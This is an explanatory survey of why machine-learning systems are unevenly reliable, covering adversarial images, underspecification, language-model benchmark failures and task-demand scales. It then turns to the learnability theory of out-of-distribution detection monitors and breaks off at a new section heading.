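Details too faint for a person to notice can sometimes change how a learned system classifies an image. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. The National Academies reproduce a well-known case involving AlexNet, the network whose 2012 results made deep learning popular. It correctly labelled a photograph of a school bus, but labelled a copy with a faint added pattern as an ostrich, although the two pictures look identical to a person.

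The large number of dimensions makes this possible. Take a simplified model that multiplies each of an image's $n$ numbers by a weight of size $w$, positive or negative, and adds up the results. An attacker shifts every number by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, so that all the effects add. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel:

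$$\text{attacker's change} = n\,\varepsilon\, w, \qquad \text{typical random change} = \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon\, w$$

For the 224-pixel image, the attacker's pattern has √150,528, or about 388, times the effect of random noise. Real networks are not linear, but an attacker with access to the parameters can calculate which direction increases the error, take a small step that way, and repeat. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, used such methods against two standard image networks. For most of the attacks, they limited the change to 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Some, but not all, of the altered images caused errors.

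An image that the network handles correctly can therefore be very close to one it gets wrong, so a safety margin cannot be measured in pixel values. How much this matters depends on whether anyone is trying to cause a failure. Fog and sensor noise are not designed to exploit a network's weights, and the factor of 388 suggests why random disturbances rarely produce a pattern that does. Deliberate attacks remain an open problem. The National Academies describe progress against simple attacks, but say that more sophisticated ones keep appearing and that successful defence is still difficult.

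### Equal scores, different failures

Irregularity can also arise without an attacker. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). These models may behave quite differently from one another on other data.

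They illustrate the idea with a simple epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person is infectious. Early data reveal only this difference. For example, $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 5$ gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 10$. The two pairs fit the first weeks equally well, but about 23% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 40% at the peak of the second.

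D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. They tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet images, on heavily corrupted versions, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

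| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |

The copies performed almost equally well on ordinary images. On pixelated images, their scores ranged from about 15% to 25% (two standard deviations either side of the average), and scores on ordinary images barely predicted which copies would do better.

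Averages understate the differences between copies. Two copies gave different labels to 16% of ordinary ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. Each copy gets about 76% of the ordinary images right. At most 16% can be right for only one copy, and these must split about evenly between the two, so at least about 68% of the images must be right for both. Their model scopes, the sets of inputs they get right, therefore mostly overlap on ordinary images. On ObjectNet, where each copy gets about 26% right, the same calculation gives a minimum overlap of less than one percentage point. So one copy's successes are fairly good evidence about another's on familiar images, but may be poor evidence in unusual conditions, where engineers would most want it.

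Larger models reduced the problem but did not remove it. The researchers also tested 30 copies of BiT, a bigger network first trained on a much larger collection of images. Pairs of copies disagreed on 6% of ImageNet images and 25% of ObjectNet images.

### Is there a safe range of easy questions?

For language models, difficulty is a natural candidate for an axis. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a range of questions easy enough that models reliably answered them correctly. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and science questions, with 15 phrasings for each. They based the difficulty scale on what people expected to find hard. For addition, the number of carries best predicted those expectations.

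Accuracy generally fell as questions got harder, but no level of difficulty was low enough to make errors improbable. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions.

These models date from 2020 to 2023, and the researchers left out models that use tools or advanced reasoning techniques. In other studies, some apparent failures on easy questions came from errors in the answer keys. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, corrected or removed faulty questions from fifteen popular benchmarks, and leading models still failed some elementary mathematics word problems.

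Results from 2026 look similar, though models now fail on different easy questions. *BrainBench* (2026) has 100 commonsense questions, five in each category. Eight Claude and GPT models all answered the same ten questions correctly every time and the same three wrongly every time. One category, on self-defeating actions, contained questions of both sorts, so the category alone would not have predicted the result. This is mainly an example, since five questions per category are too few to measure how often categories are mixed.

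*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used 85 visual puzzles that require looking back and forth across a picture, such as tracing a rope through its crossings. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which led most reasoning and coding rankings at the time, got 3.5%. When Fable 5 could write and run its own image-analysis code, it reached 50.6%. These results are only weak evidence of scattered competence, because although no puzzle was solved by all six models, the weakest model solved only two. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a set of 423 hard questions for models with web search, provides better evidence. Of those questions, 179 were answered by at least one of five models, and 49 of the 179 were answered by only one.

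Some everyday questions still cause errors too. In data that researchers collected in October 2026, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three questions about voting logistics (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). Across seven chatbots, the rate was 13.9%, and accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

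Registration deadlines change, so a chatbot can reason correctly from an old deadline and still give the wrong date. Someone judging difficulty by human intuition would have placed questions about these deadlines well inside the boundary of the chatbot's competence.

### When the same input can pass and fail

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* measured this directly by giving six recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, 54 medical cases three times each. Of the 972 responses, 44 were dangerous. These came from 34 combinations of a model and a case, and in 31 of them the model also gave at least one safe response.

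*Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models as tools for automating educational assessment and also found that several were flawless on some runs and failed completely on others.

For such models, the competent inputs do not form a fixed set. Engineers can instead define the set of inputs on which the chance of an acceptable answer is high enough:

$$\{\,x : \Pr(\text{acceptable answer to } x) \geq 1-\delta\,\}$$

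where $\delta$ is the failure rate they will accept. Finding this set takes repeated tests. A case that produces a dangerous answer 10% of the time will pass three rounds in a row with probability 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 73%.

### Averages that change smoothly

Most of the evidence for regularity concerns averages. In the brightness experiment by Guérin and colleagues, accuracy fell gradually as the images became brighter. Han and Zhang likewise note that networks make more errors as corruption becomes stronger. Even the failures in the visual puzzles have a pattern. Zhang and colleagues plotted the models' counts against the true counts and found that the models undercounted by larger amounts as the number of objects grew.

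Accuracy can decline smoothly even if the network fails abruptly on each image. Suppose each image has its own breaking point, a brightness beyond which the network gets it wrong. Accuracy at brightness $c$ is then the share of images whose breaking point lies above $c$. On this assumption, 133 of every 1,000 images in the brightness experiment had breaking points between factors 1 and 2, 252 between 2 and 3, and 173 between 3 and 4. The curve slopes gently because these breaking points are spread out. An engineer can use the curve to decide when to stop trusting the network in general, but not to identify which images will fail early.

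Accuracy in changed conditions can also often be predicted from ordinary accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared a wide range of models on several pairs of ordinary and shifted test sets, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. Models with higher ordinary accuracy generally had higher shifted accuracy, and when the two were plotted on suitably scaled axes, the points lay close to a straight line. Engineers who know the line for a given shift can estimate a new model's accuracy under that shift from its ordinary test score.

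Miller and colleagues also found that this relationship was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for classifying tissue samples from different hospitals. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports cases where models that were more accurate before the shift did worse after it. So engineers have to check that the relationship holds for the shift they care about, which requires labelled examples from the new conditions.

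This is compatible with the pixelation results because the two comparisons cover different ranges of ordinary accuracy. Miller and colleagues compared models whose ordinary accuracy varied widely. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 differed by only a tenth of a point, too little to predict their accuracy on pixelated images, so their differences on those images were scatter around the trend line. D'Amour and colleagues accept the broader trend, noting that larger models with more data tend to improve on ordinary and shifted tests together. They suggest that underspecification may account for a growing proportion of the remaining errors.

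### Scales of task demand

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2026) introduces 18 rubrics that could serve as axes of a competence envelope for language models. Each rubric rates one demand that a question makes, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

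The researchers ran 15 models on these questions and plotted success against demand. As demand rose, success fell along an S-shaped curve, steeply for some kinds of demand and gently for others. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

These ratings help to explain results that look erratic when every test is labelled "mathematics" or "reasoning". One mid-sized model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 90.5% on a set of school-level word problems, 61.8% on the easier of two sets of olympiad problems and 13.3% on the harder. Its ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5. A typical word problem demanded level 2, while typical problems in the harder olympiad set demanded about 4, and sometimes 5, on some scales.

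The team trained a separate program to estimate a model's chance of success on each question from the 18 ratings and a measure of how easily one could guess the answer. Its AUROC averaged 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on whole new benchmarks. Using a model's average accuracy as the prediction for every question would give 0.5. The ratings therefore help predict where models fail, and much of that predictive power carries over to unfamiliar material. The 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, reports that on new benchmarks AUROC fell more for reasoning models (by 0.05 to 0.11) than for the others (by 0.01 to 0.06). That is somewhat discouraging, since the strongest models now reason before answering. The team thinks the main cause is that its questions cover the possible combinations of demands too thinly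 and that too few are hard enough for the best models.

### Choosing better coordinates

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that an unevenly reliable model is useful only to the extent that people can find where it is reliable. The inputs a model handles well may look scattered when described by their pixels or words, but they may be easier to find in other coordinates.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) tested small networks on an artificial task where this can be checked exactly. Each input, or board, places four weights in five slots, and only the total in the first slot matters. A total of 24 or more turns a hidden switch on, a total of 12 or less turns it off, and anything between leaves it unchanged. The network must predict the next board's category, whose probabilities depend on the switch.

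The average error was tiny, but on specially constructed sequences the predicted probabilities were off by as much as 0.25, the size of error a network would make if it had the switch the wrong way round. Tsiokos could then score all 24,435 possible boards. The ones that networks misread were concentrated near totals of 12 and 24. Plotting the boards by the first slot's total reduces much of the irregularity to two narrow bands, a pattern that would be hard to see in a list of placements. Some failures remained even when Tsiokos supplied the correct totals. He also knew which total to look at because he had designed the task, an advantage nobody has with photographs or legal questions.

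Sometimes a useful coordinate for the envelope is obvious, as with programming language. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) sets the same 80 programming problems in mainstream and obscure languages. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the obscure languages. This sharp drop is convenient for defining an envelope because ordinary software can identify the language before the model starts work.

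Broader coordinates such as task demand have greater drawbacks. They give the odds of success for a group of similar inputs, and ability is the level at which a system succeeds only 50% of the time, which is far too high to be a safe limit. Suppose a model has an ability of 4.3 and succeeds 90% of the time at level 3. If its success rate follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, it reaches 99% only at level 1.6 and 99.9% at level 0.2. For 99.99%, the limit would fall below zero, so no question on the scale would qualify. Even these limits may be too high, because the 2024 study found more failures on easy questions than a smooth curve implies.

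The coordinates are also harder to measure than airspeed. In the demand-scale work, another language model rates each question by reading it, and the rating can be wrong if the problem's difficulty only becomes apparent when someone tries to solve it.

Any short list of coordinates treats some different inputs as identical. The school bus and its altered copy have the same brightness, contrast and subject. In the 2024 paper, Zhou and colleagues describe how a model could fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92" and succeed with "3913 + 92 =". Both versions involve two carries, so a boundary based on carries would put them on the same side.

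## When can a system learn to recognise inputs unlike its training data?

Engineers who can't find good variables for describing where a model is competent could fall back on a monitor that recognises inputs unlike the training data. They already have the training data, and they wouldn't need to know why the model fails. But they would have to train the monitor on familiar inputs alone, because nobody can collect examples of every kind of unfamiliar input. Theorists have shown that this can't succeed without assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs, and most of the sufficient assumptions are hard to check for inputs such as camera images.

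### Probably approximately correct learning

The standard framework for such questions is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. An algorithm receives random, correctly labelled examples from some source and outputs a rule for labelling new inputs. The rule is approximately correct if it mislabels at most a small share ε of new inputs from the same source. Because the random examples may be unrepresentative, PAC learning requires an approximately correct rule only with probability at least 1 − δ. A class of rules is PAC learnable if some algorithm can do this for every source and every correct rule in the class, using a number of examples that depends only on ε and δ.

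For example, a sensor reading might be acceptable up to some unknown limit. The algorithm sets its own limit at the highest acceptable reading among its examples, so it can be wrong only about readings between the two limits. Its error rate exceeds $\varepsilon$ only if all $n$ examples fall outside the range of probability $\varepsilon$ just below the true limit, which happens with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. 59 examples are enough for an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, since $0.95^{59}$ is about 0.048. The same number is enough wherever the limit lies and however the readings are distributed.

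How many examples are needed to learn a rule from a class depends on the class's flexibility, which theorists measure by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that can be accepted and rejected in every possible combination, each by some rule in the class. Upper limits have VC dimension 1, because no upper limit accepts the higher of two readings and rejects the lower. Intervals, which have a lower and an upper limit, have VC dimension 2, because no interval accepts the outer two of three readings and rejects the middle one. If the examples include both acceptable and unacceptable inputs, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension.

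### Training on one source, working with two

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs has a harder task. All its training examples come from the in-distribution source, $D_{\text{in}}$. In operation, each input comes from that source with probability 1 − α, and with probability α from an OOD source, $D_{\text{out}}$, which supplied no training examples. The risk of a rule $h$ is its overall error rate on this mixture:

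$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

In the simplest version, $R^{\text{in}}$ is the share of in-distribution inputs that the rule rejects, and $R^{\text{out}}$ is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. A rule that accepts everything has a risk of α, but it makes no mistakes on the training data, so engineers who tested it only on that data would find nothing wrong.

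Learning to recognise inputs unlike the training data is close to the problem that founded computational learning theory. Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper is usually credited with introducing PAC learning, but *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) points out that the algorithm in Valiant's paper received only positive examples. Valiant thought it reasonable to discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but was less willing to do so for non-elephants. Out-of-distribution inputs are like non-elephants because there is no natural way to sample them.

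### When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, the extended version of a 2022 conference paper, ask when an algorithm can bring its risk close to the lowest that any rule in its class achieves. They want a guarantee for every α, since the training examples contain no information about how often OOD inputs will turn up. One requirement is the linear condition:

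$$\inf_{h} R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,\inf_{h} R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,\inf_{h} R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here "inf" stands for the lowest risk that rules in the class can reach or approach. The condition in effect requires a single rule that is about as good as possible on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Overlap between the two sources can make this impossible. Suppose familiar inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, unfamiliar inputs are uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, and α is one half. Accepting everything gives an in-distribution risk of zero, and rejecting everything gives an OOD risk of zero, so the right-hand side of the equation is zero. But an input between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely to have come from either source. Half of all inputs fall in this range, and the monitor is wrong about half of those whether it accepts or rejects them. The lowest possible combined risk is therefore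 0.25, so the linear condition fails.

The best rule also changes with α:

| Share of OOD inputs (α) | Risk if the monitor accepts up to 1 | Risk if it accepts up to 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

An algorithm cannot learn which of these rules to use, because the training examples look the same in every row. Accepting a share $p$ of the overlap doesn't solve this. The monitor's risk then exceeds the lowest possible by $0.4(1-p)$ when α is 0.1 and by $0.4p$ when α is 0.9, and one of these excesses is always at least 0.2, however many examples the algorithm receives.

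A guarantee for every possible pair of sources must cover some pairs that overlap like this. Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can meet such a guarantee when the class contains at least two different accept-or-reject rules. They prove a similar result for AUROC.

Some of the difficulty comes from not knowing α. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives the algorithm α in advance, which makes some overlapping cases learnable. But "learnable" only means that the algorithm approaches the best achievable risk, which in the example is still 0.25.

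### Sources that do not overlap

The support of a distribution is the part of the input space where it places probability. If the two supports do not overlap, as might be the case for photographs of streets and photographs of the sea bed, the ambiguity in the last example disappears. Fang and colleagues show that, for many classes of rules, this is still not enough for a system to learn to recognise inputs unlike its training data.

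In one example, familiar inputs are uniform over two blocks, 0 to 1 and 2 to 3, and unfamiliar ones lie between 1.25 and 1.75. The monitor can accept only a single interval. The interval from 0 to 3 accepts every familiar input, and the interval from 0 to 1 rejects every unfamiliar one, but no interval does both. At α = 0.5, the monitor minimises its risk, at 0.25, by rejecting one of the familiar blocks. At α = 0.1, accepting everything from 0 to 3 gives a lower risk than rejecting a block. So the linear condition fails again, this time because the rules are too simple.

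The general theorem covers any class with a finite VC dimension, provided that each input is rejected by at least one rule and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. This is a problem because finite VC dimension is what makes ordinary learning possible.

More flexible rules remove the obstacle if the number of possible inputs is finite and the class of rules includes essentially every way of dividing them into accepted and rejected. The monitor can then accept exactly the inputs that appeared in training. If no input can be both familiar and OOD, it never accepts an OOD input. With $m$ possible inputs, the expected share of familiar inputs that it rejects after $n$ examples is at most $m/(en)$, where $e$ is about 2.718. For 1,000 possible inputs, about 37,000 examples bring this bound down to 1%.

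A digital camera can produce only a finite number of images. But a 224-by-224-pixel colour image contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. A monitor that accepted only images it had stored would reject every new photograph.

Fang and colleagues also consider a finite list of possible in-distribution sources. With enough examples, an algorithm can identify which source they came from and use a rule prepared for it. Their compatibility condition requires that, for each source and any tolerance, there is a single rule within that tolerance of both the lowest in-distribution risk and the lowest OOD risk for every OOD source that could accompany that in-distribution source. For bounded input spaces, they prove that OOD detection is learnable exactly when this condition holds, and that the excess risk can shrink almost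 as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

They consider this case realistic because researchers have only finitely many data sets to train on. That seems generous. If the list has one entry, the algorithm in the theorem could ignore its examples and output a built-in rule. The theorem shows that a good algorithm exists, but finding it requires knowing the list and the OOD sources, and a carmaker has no such list for street scenes.

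Fang and colleagues obtain a more informative positive result by limiting how unevenly inputs can be spread. They assume that an equal mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs has a density between $1/b$ and $b$ throughout a known region, and that some rule in a class of limited flexibility separates the two kinds perfectly. Any part of the region without familiar inputs must then contain unfamiliar ones. This suggests accepting all the training examples while accepting as little of the region as possible.

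A short calculation shows why that works. Familiar inputs have a density of at least $2/b$ wherever they occur, so if the monitor wrongly rejects a share $\varepsilon$ of them, the volume it wrongly rejects is at most $b\varepsilon/2$. The volume it wrongly accepts can't be larger than this, because the perfect rule would then accept a smaller total volume and would have been chosen instead. Unfamiliar inputs have a density of at most $2b$, so the monitor accepts at most a share $b^2\varepsilon$ of them. With $b = 3$, a monitor that wrongly rejects 0.1% of familiar inputs wrongly accepts at most 0.9% of unfamiliar ones.

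### Guarantees without a fixed number of examples

Fang and colleagues require the same rate of improvement for every pair of sources considered. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability and compare it with a weaker, non-uniform kind. A non-uniform algorithm keeps drawing examples until it has enough, and although it must eventually stop, nobody can give an upper limit on the number beforehand. Engineers can therefore plan how much data to collect only in the uniform case.

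Their basic method is deliberately cautious. Given a set $S$ of training examples, the algorithm considers every pair of sources that the assumptions allow and that could have produced $S$. It accepts an input only if none of those pairs places the input in the OOD support:

$$\mathcal{B}(S) = \bigcap_{S \,\subseteq\, \operatorname{supp}(D_{\text{in}})} \operatorname{supp}(D_{\text{out}})^{c}$$

The superscript $c$ stands for everything outside the set. A monitor built this way never accepts an OOD input, so all of its risk comes from rejecting familiar inputs.

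If we assume only that the training distribution and the OOD source have disjoint supports, any input outside the training set might belong to the OOD source. The monitor therefore accepts only the training examples themselves and rejects almost every new continuous reading, even a valid one, because new readings almost never match a training example exactly.

No other algorithm can avoid the problem. Suppose an algorithm has drawn 1,000 examples, all between 0 and 1. Their source may cover the whole range, or it may have a gap one millionth wide, with every OOD input at a single point inside the gap. If the source covers the whole range, the chance that any of the 1,000 examples falls where the gap would be is at most 0.1%, so the examples almost never distinguish the two cases. The gap could be in infinitely many places, and a narrower gap would cause the same problem after a billion examples.

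Garov and Chaudhuri turn this into a lower limit on risk. Let λ be the highest average risk of the algorithm over all these cases. An algorithm that accepts the point in the gap accepts every OOD input, for a risk of at least α. To keep its average risk down to λ, it must therefore accept any given point with probability at most λ/α. But when there is no gap, this means that it accepts on average at most a share λ/α of the familiar inputs and rejects the rest:

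$$\lambda \;\geq\; (1-\alpha)\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\right) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda \;\geq\; \alpha(1-\alpha)$$

If one input in ten is out of distribution, the lower limit on the risk is 0.09. A monitor that accepts every input has a risk of 0.10, so learning can reduce the risk by at most 0.01.

The proof also refuted a conjecture from the 2022 paper, in which Fang and colleagues suggested that a class learnable in the ordinary way would also be learnable here if, for each pair of sources, it contained a rule close to the best on both. The counterexample uses rules that accept everything between 0 and 1 except a single point. This class has VC dimension 1, because none of its rules rejects two points in the range, but no finite set of familiar examples shows which point to exclude.

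Letting the algorithm ask whether particular inputs belong to the familiar set doesn't solve this either. Valiant's original model allows such questions and requires that the algorithm never accept an input outside the set. Hanneke and colleagues show that a nearly identical class is unlearnable in this model if the input space is infinite. Engineers who use hand-picked test cases to find the edge of the training data face much the same problem, unless they can assume that the region they are looking for has some minimum size.

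### Assumptions that make detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri examine several assumptions of that sort, all in addition to disjoint supports.

| Added assumption | What the monitor accepts | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | No | No |
| OOD inputs are more than a known distance τ from the familiar support | Anything within τ of a training example | Yes | If the familiar support has a known maximum width |
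| The density of either source is smooth to a known degree | Small cells containing enough training examples | Yes | If the familiar support has a known maximum width |
| The familiar support is convex | The convex hull of the examples | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The familiar support is convex and its source has a density | The convex hull of the examples | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

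Distance is the easiest condition to understand. If every out-of-distribution input is more than τ from every familiar one, the monitor can safely accept any input within τ of a training example. As training examples accumulate, the accepted inputs gradually cover the familiar region.

No fixed number of examples is enough for familiar regions of every size. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and 3,000 widely separated places, of which 2,000 are familiar and equally common. The examples cover at most 1,000 of the familiar places, so at least half of familiar inputs come from places absent from training. A monitor cannot distinguish these places from the 1,000 unfamiliar ones. If it rejects every new place, its risk is at least $(1-\alpha)/2$, and if it accepts every new place, its risk is α.

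Knowing the familiar region's maximum width removes this problem, but the number of examples still grows very fast with the number of measured quantities. Garov and Chaudhuri's argument implies that about 2,400 examples are enough for a risk of 5% with 95% confidence when there is one quantity, the familiar region is at most one unit wide and τ is 0.1. For two quantities the figure is about 155,000, for three about 11 million, and for ten about 9 × 10<sup>20</sup>. In practice, far fewer examples could be enough, because Garov and Chaudhuri did not try to minimise these figures and real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images.

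It is also unclear where τ would come from. In the brightness experiment by Guérin and colleagues, the images became gradually less like the training photographs, with no gap between familiar and unfamiliar ones. There may well be a gap between photographs of streets and photographs of the sea bed, but there is none between streets at noon and streets at dusk.

Smoothness helps even when no gap separates familiar inputs from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. The assumption, called Hölder continuity, is that a density changes by at most $Cr^{\gamma}$ over a distance $r$, for known constants $C$ and $\gamma$. If the OOD density is smooth, OOD inputs can't be concentrated in a tiny region. With disjoint supports, the OOD density is zero at every familiar input, so if $C$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is 1, it is at most 0.01 anywhere within 0.005 of a familiar input. If familiar readings lie between 0 and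 1, a monitor that accepts readings within 0.005 of a training example will therefore accept at most about 1% of OOD inputs. If the familiar density is smooth instead, the monitor divides the space into cells and accepts inputs that fall in cells with enough training examples.

If the set of familiar inputs is convex, everything inside the convex hull of the training examples is familiar. However, the hull can miss most familiar inputs when there is more than one measured quantity. For a single quantity, the hull is the range between the lowest and highest examples, and accepting everything in that range works well. In two dimensions, 99% of the probability of familiar inputs might lie on the rim of a disc. The hull of any finite number of examples is a polygon that touches the rim only at its corners, so it captures at most 1% of familiar inputs. Assuming that the inputs have a probability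 density rules this case out, because a density puts no probability on the rim, but it can still put nearly all of it very close to the rim. The hull also works badly for photographs, because new images almost always fall outside it.

### Learning from positive examples

The algorithm that found an upper limit from 59 examples used only acceptable readings. This worked because the range of readings below an upper limit has a convenient shape. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) observes that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection with accept-or-reject rules amounts to learning from positive examples only, a problem theorists have studied since the 1980s.

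The standard algorithm accepts an input only if every rule that fits the examples also accepts it, which is the same caution as in Garov and Chaudhuri's method. It succeeds exactly when the class of all finite intersections of the rules has a finite VC dimension. Upper limits meet this condition because the intersection of two upper limits is the lower one, so intersecting them adds no new rules. Half-planes, which accept everything on one side of a straight line, have a VC dimension of 3, but their intersections include all convex polygons. Given any number of points around a circle, some convex polygon contains any chosen subset and leaves out the rest, so the VC dimension of the intersections is infinite. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, describe the results as largely negative, with almost no interesting classes learnable.

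The monitor may also have to take a particular form, such as a network with a fixed architecture, which limits it to a certain class of input sets. The safest set may not be in that class. Ben-David and colleagues determined when an algorithm restricted to the class can still succeed. In one of their examples, the inputs are whole numbers, and the familiar set is {1}, {2} or {1, 2, i} for some number i greater than 2. After many 1s and many 2s, the safest set is {1, 2}, which is not in the class. Their algorithm instead picks i at random from a list of $N$ numbers, so it accepts any particular wrong number with probability at most $1/N$. A class is learnable under this restriction exactly when it has a finite VC dimension and allows the algorithm to spread its risk across wrong inputs in this way.

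*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) proves that, for one class, the standard axioms of mathematics do not determine whether a learning algorithm that uses no randomness exists. This happens only on certain uncountable input spaces. For countable spaces, which include everything a digital sensor can produce, the paper gives conditions that determine whether such an algorithm exists.

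### What unlabelled inputs can add

Extra data make the theory considerably more optimistic. Lee and colleagues give the algorithm unlabelled samples from a reference distribution $\mathcal{D}$ as well as familiar examples. If $\mathcal{D}^{\star}$ is the mixture that the monitor will face in operation, they require, for some known σ between 0 and 1 and $q \geq 1$,

$$\mathcal{D}^{\star}(A) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathcal{D}(A)^{1/q} \quad \text{for every set of inputs } A$$

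Anything rare in the reference samples must also be fairly rare in operation. If half the reference samples are real operating inputs and the other half are irrelevant, this holds with σ = 1/2 and $q = 1$. Under this condition, every class with a finite VC dimension becomes learnable, including half-planes. The number of samples needed grows roughly as $1/(\varepsilon\sigma)^{2q}$, so with $q = 1$, halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ requires about four times as many samples.

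A carmaker could use footage from customers' cars as the reference without paying anyone to label it. The algorithm could then learn to reject regions where footage is common but training examples are absent. However, if a new kind of vehicle has probability zero under the reference distribution, the guarantee requires that it also have probability zero on the road.

Unlabelled data can leave it unclear whether a detector's scores have changed because familiar inputs have drifted, perhaps as a camera lens ages, or because OOD inputs have begun to arrive. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes an impossibility theorem, based on this ambiguity, about recalibrating a detector from an unlabelled stream.

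The distribution of scores can also stay the same when the inputs change. Suppose familiar inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the score is the distance from 0.5. A new source that is uniform between 0.5 and 1, or between 0 and 0.5, produces exactly the same distribution of scores, so a monitor that uses only this score raises alarms equally often for all three. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that every single-number score misses some changes of this kind, unless it identifies the input almost exactly. The proof constructs the distributions that a score would miss, but doesn't show how often a system would meet one.

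### Worst cases, and origin versus error

The impossibility theorems concern the worst case. An algorithm fails if its risk stays high for even one pair of sources that the assumptions allow. Garov and Chaudhuri liken this to an adversary who tailors the pair to the algorithm, and note that no such adversary picks the data for a benchmark. Many detectors can therefore separate one collection of photographs from another very well without contradicting any of the theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that benchmark data may have helpful properties, such as distance between the sources, but concede that their theory generally falls short of explaining the practical success. A good benchmark result is evidence about one pair of sources, and the OOD inputs that a car meets on the road come from a different source.

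In the theorems, a monitor's success also depends largely on whether it identifies where an input came from. Fang and colleagues assume that every OOD input belongs to a class absent from the training data, so the classifier will mislabel any that the monitor accepts. Garov and Chaudhuri define OOD by source alone, so an input can count as OOD even if the model handles it correctly.

The overlap example, with familiar inputs between 0 and 1 and others between 0.5 and 1.5, shows the difference. Suppose that the model answers correctly up to 1.2 and wrongly beyond. A monitor that accepts inputs up to 1.2 then makes no mistakes about the model's competence, but its risk as an OOD detector is 0.35. A monitor that accepts inputs up to 1 has the lowest possible risk, 0.25, but it rejects the inputs between 1 and 1.2, a fifth of the OOD inputs, even though the model answers them correctly.

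Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that predicting the source of an input in the overlap makes little sense, since a classifier will usually treat identical inputs identically, and that some OOD inputs may be easy to classify. They propose looking for other definitions of risk. One already exists in PQ learning, a 2020 framework that *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes. The algorithm receives labelled examples from the old source and unlabelled inputs from the new one. It must make few errors on the new source while rarely abstaining on the old one. Because it may abstain, it can do this without assuming anything about how the two sources are related.

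## What do out-of-distribution detectors measure?

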